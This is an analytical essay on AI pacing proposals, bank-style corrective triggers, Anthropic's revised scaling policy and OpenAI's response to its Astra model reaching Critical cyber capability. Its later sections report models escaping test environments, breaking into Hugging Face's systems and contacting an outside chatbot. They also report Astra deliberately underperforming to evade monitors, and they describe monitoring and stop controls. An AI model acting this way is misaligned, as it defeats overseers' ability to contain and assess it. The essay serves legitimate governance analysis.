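In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive took up the idea in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for slowing the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". This follows the same reasoning as the formula, with the lead time taken as given and the pace adjusted to fit.

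*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a follow-up essay published in November, outlines a law with five principles, one of which is a speed limit on AI systems improving their successors. Häggström (2026) quotes the main passage in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. AI already helps with many small parts of AI research, and at the far extreme it could build its own successors without human involvement. Amodei wants "a principled way to draw a line somewhere between these extremes", and suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which developers could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

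A fixed wait slows fast progress much more than slow progress. Suppose each generation of models adds 7 points and helps build the next. The table shows the yearly gain in points if all progress stops during the wait.

| Time to build the next generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 14 | 13 | 11 | 9 |
| 60 days | 43 | 35 | 21 | 17 |
| 14 days | 183 | 91 | 35 | 25 |

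At roughly today's pace, a 14-day wait hardly matters. If AI could build its successor in two weeks, a 90-day wait would cut growth by almost nine-tenths. However quickly AI worked, growth could not exceed about 28 points a year, because at most four 90-day waits fit into a year. That makes the proposal an attractive safeguard against sudden acceleration, and officials can apply it without first measuring the growth rate.

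The table exaggerates the effect, since researchers would keep working with older models during the wait. Developers could also respond by making each generation a bigger jump. The rule still contains a sharp threshold, because somebody has to decide which models are "significantly" more capable. If that meant a gain of 5 points, a developer could produce a series of 4-point improvements and never wait. Measuring each model against the last one that went through a waiting period would prevent this.

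Other proposals limit something easier to adjust. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, mention capping the percentage of a company's computing power that it uses for research and development. Regulators could lower such a cap gradually as the danger rose, as a graded response, but they would have to lower it a long way to slow research much. If computing power and researchers' work matter equally, as in Cotra's arithmetic on research speed, halving the computing power for research slows the discovery of better methods by only about 30%. Halving the pace would require cutting that computing power to a quarter. Companies would also argue over which computing counts as research.

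In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposes using perplexity, a measure of pretraining quality, as a common metric for comparing developers and a basis for future efforts to set the pace of AI development. Cotra called it a natural metric for limits, according to Mowshowitz, who supports publishing the figures but sees two obstacles. Perplexity doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining, and companies' scores are hard to compare because they divide text into units differently and train on different data. A limit on perplexity alone would push effort into later training. Nobody has worked out which level of perplexity corresponds to which dangerous ability, so regulators could use it to track how fast models are changing but not how close they are to a danger.

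The last of Amodei's five principles would tie the pace to safety work. According to Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI*, capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of models that lacked matching gains in safety and security. A developer with good safeguards could then move faster, whereas a waiting period treats careful and careless companies alike. The principle would also bring back the difficulty of judging whether a safeguard is good enough.

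### Too slow, or not slow enough

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, although safety and security work can continue. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. OpenAI had separately slowed its work on Astra.

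Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, considers the 14 days almost worthless. If AI is six generations away from escaping its developers' control, six 14-day waits add up to 84 days. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would add up to 12 to 18 months. Häggström compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that slowing to 50 is not enough when the driver can't see the edge, and that the only sensible thing is to stop.

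The comparison is a good one. Slowing down is enough only if the driver can then stop within the distance they can see. A car needs roughly 70 metres to stop from 90 kilometres an hour and 30 metres from 50, so only the lower speed is safe if the driver can see 40 metres ahead, and neither is safe if they can see only one. For AI, whether slowing down is enough depends on how far ahead the tests can detect danger. Amodei believes that developers can build AI safely if they slow down enough, while Häggström thinks they have almost no idea where the edge is. The biology trials, which left Anthropic unable to say whether its models were dangerous, support Häggström's view. But in the cyber tests, models completed more steps of the simulated attack for months before any finished it, which suggests that some dangers are visible in advance.

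Competition explains much of the gap between 14 days and 90. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure on AI companies to keep up with rivals and satisfy investors. In *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) quotes Amodei calling even the six-week delay "very substantial". Parekh reports from the essay that only a few months usually separate the American developers, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A company that trains two new generations a year would lose 28 days a year with a 14-day wait, but 180 days with a 90-day one. With the longer wait, it could lose its lead within a year, and a less careful rival might then reach the dangerous capability first.

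A law that imposed the same wait on every American company would remove that problem within the United States. But it would not bind Chinese developers, and waiting 180 days a year could use up a six-month lead just as quickly. Amodei proposes combining the limits with export controls on chips and negotiations with China. Häggström replies that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever its rivals do. Amodei rejects a full pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

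Some critics object less to the length of the wait than to who proposed it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and observes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive suggested slowing it. A limit on pace that applies equally to everyone tends to preserve the leader's position. The November plan partly meets this objection by giving an agency the power to lengthen the wait and outside testers the power to block training. Until a law exists, though, Anthropic decides how long to wait and can reverse that decision.

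Others doubt Anthropic's motive. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that sceptics saw the company's call for a slowdown earlier in 2026, just after it filed confidentially to sell shares, as business strategy. A real delay is harder to dismiss as marketing than an essay is. But Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the November measures, so investors do not seem to have expected the delay to cost much. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and a rule can be good even if the company proposing it benefits.

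Governments may be too slow to impose any limit in time. Hashim and colleagues judge the prospects for quick federal legislation poor but not hopeless, and think American states could act sooner. A report commissioned by California's governor recommended in November that the state be able to "cap" AI systems' improvement of their successors. In Congress, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy have put forward the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer. The lead time has to include those 18 months. Under the earlier assumptions about testing, Congress would have to pass the law while capabilities were still about 28 points below the dangerous level if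 they were rising 14 points a year, or about 52 points below it if they were rising 28 points a year.

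## Does the response happen when the line is reached?

A trigger set well ahead of the danger achieves nothing unless somebody acts on it. In the 1980s, American bank regulators let insolvent lenders stay open, and taxpayers eventually paid about $124 billion. Congress then required regulators to act. AI developers can mostly still change their own rules, and in 2026 the two best-known rules came under strain.

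### Compulsory steps for banks

Many of the lenders that failed in the 1980s were savings and loan associations, which took deposits and made mortgages. Regulators required them to hold a minimum level of capital, which is the amount by which a lender's assets exceed its debts. When lenders began to fall short, the regulators cut the minimum from 5% to 4% in 1980 and to 3% in 1982, hoping the industry would recover. Delay made matters worse, because the owners of an insolvent lender have little left to lose from a risky bet.

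A 1991 law introduced "prompt corrective action", a series of levels with required responses. The table simplifies the original limits. Banks also had to meet other ratios, and regulators later raised some of the limits.

| Category | Capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% to 10% | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
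| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Must file a plan to restore capital within 45 days, and faces limits on growth and dividends |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Must usually raise capital or merge, and faces limits on executives' pay |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | Regulators must usually take over the bank within 90 days |

A 2007 GAO review found that regulators generally took the required steps. The financial crisis then put many more banks through the process. In *Bank Regulation* (2011), the GAO found that the vast majority of banks that entered the process for lack of capital went on to fail. Relative to their assets, their failures cost the deposit insurance fund about as much as the failures of banks that had never entered the process. Most regulators still thought the rules were useful because they encouraged banks to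 hold more capital and made closures more orderly.

The main fault was in the indicator, because capital falls only when a bank admits its losses, which may be long after its loans have gone bad. Suppose a bank's books show assets of $100 million and debts of $98 million, so it has just reached the last level. If its loans are really worth $15 million less, the bank is already $13 million short of what it owes, and closing it promptly cannot save the fund from a loss. Bank examiners had often noticed weak management or risky lending well before capital fell, and the GAO recommended that regulators consider triggers other than capital.

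Officials could also help a bank avoid crossing a line. In May 2008 IndyMac, a large California mortgage lender, received $18 million from its parent company. A senior regulator allowed it to record the money as if it had arrived by the end of March, which kept the bank in the top category. The consequence it avoided was the mildest in the table, but IndyMac had good reason to fear it because it depended on brokers for deposits. The bank failed that July, costing the insurance fund more than $10 billion, and the Treasury's inspector general disclosed the backdating in December.

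So the law largely solved the problem of regulators who would not act, but readings still came too late. Silicon Valley Bank was still in the top category in March 2023 when depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day.

### Credit Suisse: a response without a reading

Nine days after Silicon Valley Bank closed, the Swiss authorities acted against Credit Suisse, although its main capital ratio was far above the level that would trigger a write-off of its bonds. Many of these bonds would lose their value if the ratio fell below 7%, and at the end of 2022 it was 14.1%. But clients had been withdrawing money for months, and on 19 March 2023 the government arranged for UBS, a rival, to buy the bank. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, ordered Credit Suisse to write off about 16 billion francs of the bonds entirely. Shareholders, who normally lose everything before bondholders lose anything, received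 UBS shares worth about 3 billion francs.

FINMA relied on a second trigger in the contracts, which allowed a write-off if the bank needed extraordinary government support to survive, and on an emergency order the government had issued the same day. Bondholders sued. In October 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court ruled that the write-off was unlawful, partly because the bank still had enough capital. FINMA said it would appeal.

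The discretionary trigger let officials respond to a run that did not show up in the capital ratio. But investors could not tell from the published ratio when they would lose their money, and the legality of the response was still in dispute years later. A developer that adds "or if we judge it necessary" to a capability threshold gets the same flexibility and the same kind of dispute, except that the people making the judgement work for the company that bears the burden of responding.

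### Anthropic rewrites its promise

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, was the model for the if-then commitments that Karnofsky later described. The company said it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if they did not. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe what happened to that promise. They work at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, but are writing in a personal capacity.

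Anthropic's policy had an escape clause from the start. In the 2023 version, it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The clause in the second version was much broader. If another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards and would then make the case for regulation to the US government. With several companies a few months apart, that condition could easily be met, so by then the promise was firm only as long as competitors kept equivalent safeguards.

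Anthropic did not invoke the clause. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version without the language that implied a pause. Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights became a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic said it would "strive to advance" this recommendation but did not promise to follow it alone. The company also withdrew its duty, at an earlier research threshold, to make the case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. It kept its existing third-level safeguards.

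In place of the pause, Anthropic promised to publish more. Every three to six months it would issue a Risk Report assessing the overall danger from its models and explaining why the company was going ahead. If that explanation rested partly on what competitors were doing, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to approve the report. Anthropic would also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for security and other safeguards. It described these goals as "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and would grade its own progress on them. The company also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it could do so at similar cost.

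Anthropic doubted, as Karnofsky did, that one company could build the safeguards imagined for the highest levels. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND said that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the upper levels so they were easy to meet, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

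Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, added two arguments about incentives. The first was that a developer that paused alone would fall behind and less careful ones would take the lead, while regulation strong enough to bind everyone looked unlikely. The second was that a heavy penalty for reaching a threshold gave the company a reason not to declare that it had reached one. Karnofsky described this pressure on risk assessments from inside the company.

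Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to mostly accept it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest statement of what the company would do to a promise it would not keep. They also thought that invoking the escape clause would have tempted the company to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small. They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause would have credibly signaled that the company took the danger seriously, and a report that admits high risk but justifies going ahead would not get the same reaction.

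Other critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe the pause was binding when the escape clause made it conditional, and Williams and Freund agree that the company failed to correct that impression. No model had clearly reached a threshold that required a pause, so Anthropic did not skip a pause it had committed to. But the charge of a broken promise is fair in one sense, because the purpose of deciding in advance was to bind the company when the response became burdensome, and it changed the rule when its leaders could see that moment approaching.

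The episode also supports the claim that sharp thresholds make a dropped commitment easy to spot. Outsiders noticed the missing promise at once and could say exactly what had been removed. It is much harder to tell whether the new goals are weaker or stronger than the old policy's unwritten upper levels.

### Astra reaches Critical

OpenAI's rule was still in force when the time came to apply it. The framework required the company to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. For a model "forecasted to reach" that level, it required extra safeguards during development but no halt. If tests suggested that a model might already be at Critical, the Safety Advisory Group could choose when to ask for a closer study.

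On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had Critical cyber capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, based this judgment on tests and expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, let other work continue, and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework.

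A second event makes the response harder to interpret. In July a different, unreleased OpenAI model had escaped from its test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's chief scientist said the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated it. After the break-in, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. Its September account links that pause to the break-in and not to the Critical threshold, so an accident caused at least part of the largest visible response.

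The table sets the company's actions beside the closest provision of the framework.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's finding | What the framework required | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Could not rule out Critical | Extra safeguards during development, if it forecast that Astra would reach Critical | Paused Astra work that fell short of new security controls |
| 18 August | Astra may be Critical | The same | Kept many Astra tasks paused and its largest planned training run on hold, and said it would revise the framework |
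| 28 August | No final finding announced | The same | Restarted the large training run |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical | A halt until it had specified adequate safeguards, and enough protection during development and before release | Judged its safeguards sufficient and announced no further halt |
| 3 September | Astra is Critical | Enough protection for release | Released Astra, with its strongest cyber abilities limited to selected users |

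The final finding rested on benchmarks and on an attack Astra developed. OpenAI reported that the model had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and used them to take control of the computer running it. At first only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work, with a programme for vetted defenders to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

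Whether OpenAI kept its rule depends on what counts as specifying a safeguard. The company can reasonably say that it had worked out and installed the necessary protection before it reached its finding, so it no longer had a reason to halt. But the framework set no published Critical standard for checking that claim, and a 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had called even the High standard "super vague". *Preparedness Framework* had also said that OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, but the company announced only that it would update it. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to set out its new training practices.

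The evidence on the safeguards was mixed. On OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for its predecessor. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, although classifiers and account checks should stop some of those. In simulated tests where a model could cheat by attacking nearby systems, the predecessor tried in 56% of cases and Astra never did. However, OpenAI was relying partly on monitoring to justify the release, and its *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected.

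People also disputed who was left to apply the rule. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks, but OpenAI said the team remained.

### From a halt to a sorting of tasks

The written rule was a sharp threshold, but the response was graded. OpenAI reviewed its research tasks one by one, and each could restart once it met the new security requirements. Safety research moved to the secure systems first. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold even after the large training run had restarted. Ordinary users could use the model before they could use its most dangerous abilities. Release came 27 days after the first warning and two days after the announcement that Astra was Critical.

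On the evidence OpenAI published, this was probably a better response than stopping everything, which would also have stopped the tests that showed what Astra could do and the work on making it safer. But the order of events suits a company that wants to release a model. If OpenAI had declared Astra Critical on 7 August, the framework would have required a halt until it had specified the safeguards. OpenAI avoided a halt by waiting until the safeguards were ready before making the declaration. Nothing in the public record shows that it delayed on purpose, and gathering more evidence before a serious finding is normal. A rule could prevent such a delay by treating the threshold as crossed when a company cannot rule out that it has been, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

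The threat of a halt may still have mattered. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August, while OpenAI was holding back training, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. OpenAI, whose policy still contained a halt, slowed down, while Anthropic, which had removed the pause from its policy, did not. This is weak evidence that the written rule made the difference, because there were only two companies, their models differed, and there was also a break-in at Hugging Face.

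A smaller trigger shows more clearly how a response can lag. In August OpenAI said that after a top-priority alert, staff should pause the activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. On 20 September a model in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports these details but does not say whether the alert had top priority. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

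OpenAI has since automated some of the decision. The safeguards it described on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk* automatically stop a research task when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. A central control can also cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function. Automation makes sense for a response this small and reversible, but it would be a poor way to decide whether to cancel a training run that cost billions.

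### Would companies keep smaller promises?

Companies so far seem to keep moderate duties and avoid very large ones. Anthropic put its third-level safeguards in place at what it called a reasonable cost, and kept them when it dropped its commitment to pause. OpenAI added safeguards at High and made its commitment to halt at Critical more flexible. But companies also reached the lower levels first, when competition was less intense, so the design of the rules may not explain the difference.

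In a simple model, a company responds when the line is reached only if it expects to lose at least as much by breaking its promise as by keeping it. Suppose it would lose 30 units by making the full response and 10 units, through lost trust, by publicly breaking a promise. If it has promised to make the full response all at once, it will break that promise. If the response is split into five steps of 6 units, each step is worth taking as long as a breach would still lose the company 10 units and outsiders would notice at least 60% of breaches. If they would notice only a third, the expected penalty is 3.3 units and the company skips every step. Splitting the response also doesn't help if the loss of trust is proportional to the breach, because skipping one step would then lose the company only 2 units.

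Graded duties will probably work better where someone outside the company checks each step and treats small breaches as real ones. Bank regulators do this with quarterly reports and resident examiners. Anthropic's new goals mostly lack this outside check, since the company sets them, grades its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports. Williams and Freund point out that independent review of the reports is required only in narrow circumstances.

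Sharp lines can also be weakened without drawing much notice. The savings and loan regulators lowered theirs one percentage point at a time, and each cut looked like a technical adjustment. Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause was conspicuous because the promise was in plain words. Raising a test-score threshold from 80 to 85 would have been less noticeable.

### What the law now enforces

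Voluntary promises have acquired some legal force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. It also forbids materially false statements about compliance, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice commit to applying a framework of their own, and the European Commission can fine a developer that breaches the AI Act's duties up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

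California's law lets a developer change its safety framework, but after a material change the developer must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore have legally dropped its commitment to pause, as long as it explained why. A company would violate the law if it reached its line and ignored it, but not if it moved the line first. Under prompt corrective action, by contrast, Congress wrote the duty to respond, and a bank cannot amend it.

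An early dispute showed how much compliance can depend on a framework's wording. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore the new law, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. This was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The framework's requirements for using a model with High cyber capability widely inside the company include safeguards against a misaligned model. But the accompanying description of the risk refers to such a model "in conjunction with" the ability to act alone for long periods, so readers can disagree about whether the safeguards are required when a model lacks that ability.

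Companies have also separated their legal duties from their broader promises. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties alongside its scaling policy. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for the Californian and European rules, and said that the Preparedness Framework would continue to cover practices beyond what the law requires. A court might still treat the two as connected, since OpenAI says the new document applies relevant parts of the older one. But if only the new document is binding, the halt at Critical may have no more legal force than it had in 2023. A company could then put its most ambitious promises in a document that isn't legally binding, which would at least avoid punishing it for making them.

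### A record of kept and broken triggers

Nobody yet knows whether companies follow sharp thresholds or graded responses more faithfully, because no public body keeps a register of what happens when a model approaches a line. The register would need an entry for each trigger on the day a company adopts it, with the indicator, the required response and the deadline. Later entries would give each reading, the date of the decision, what the company did, how long it took and what losses the delay caused. Outsiders would also need to see whether each safeguard worked, because a company could meet the deadline with a weak one.

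The register must include rules that companies change before they apply. Otherwise Anthropic's pause rule would never appear as a failure, because no model had clearly triggered it. For every change, the register should show how close the latest measurement was to the line. Relaxing a rule when models are years from the line may reflect better knowledge, but relaxing it a month before a test is more suspicious. The register should also include false alarms, because otherwise the company that responds on the weakest evidence would look the most reliable.

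Even a good register would take years to show whether companies keep graded duties more often than sharp ones. If companies kept 80% of their graded duties and 50% of their sharp ones, researchers would need about 39 cases of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At six cases a year in total, that would take 13 years. Companies also choose their own rules, so one design might look better than it is because careful companies prefer it. Regulators could learn something sooner by assigning different designs to similar small duties that arise often, such as deadlines for fixing jailbreaks.
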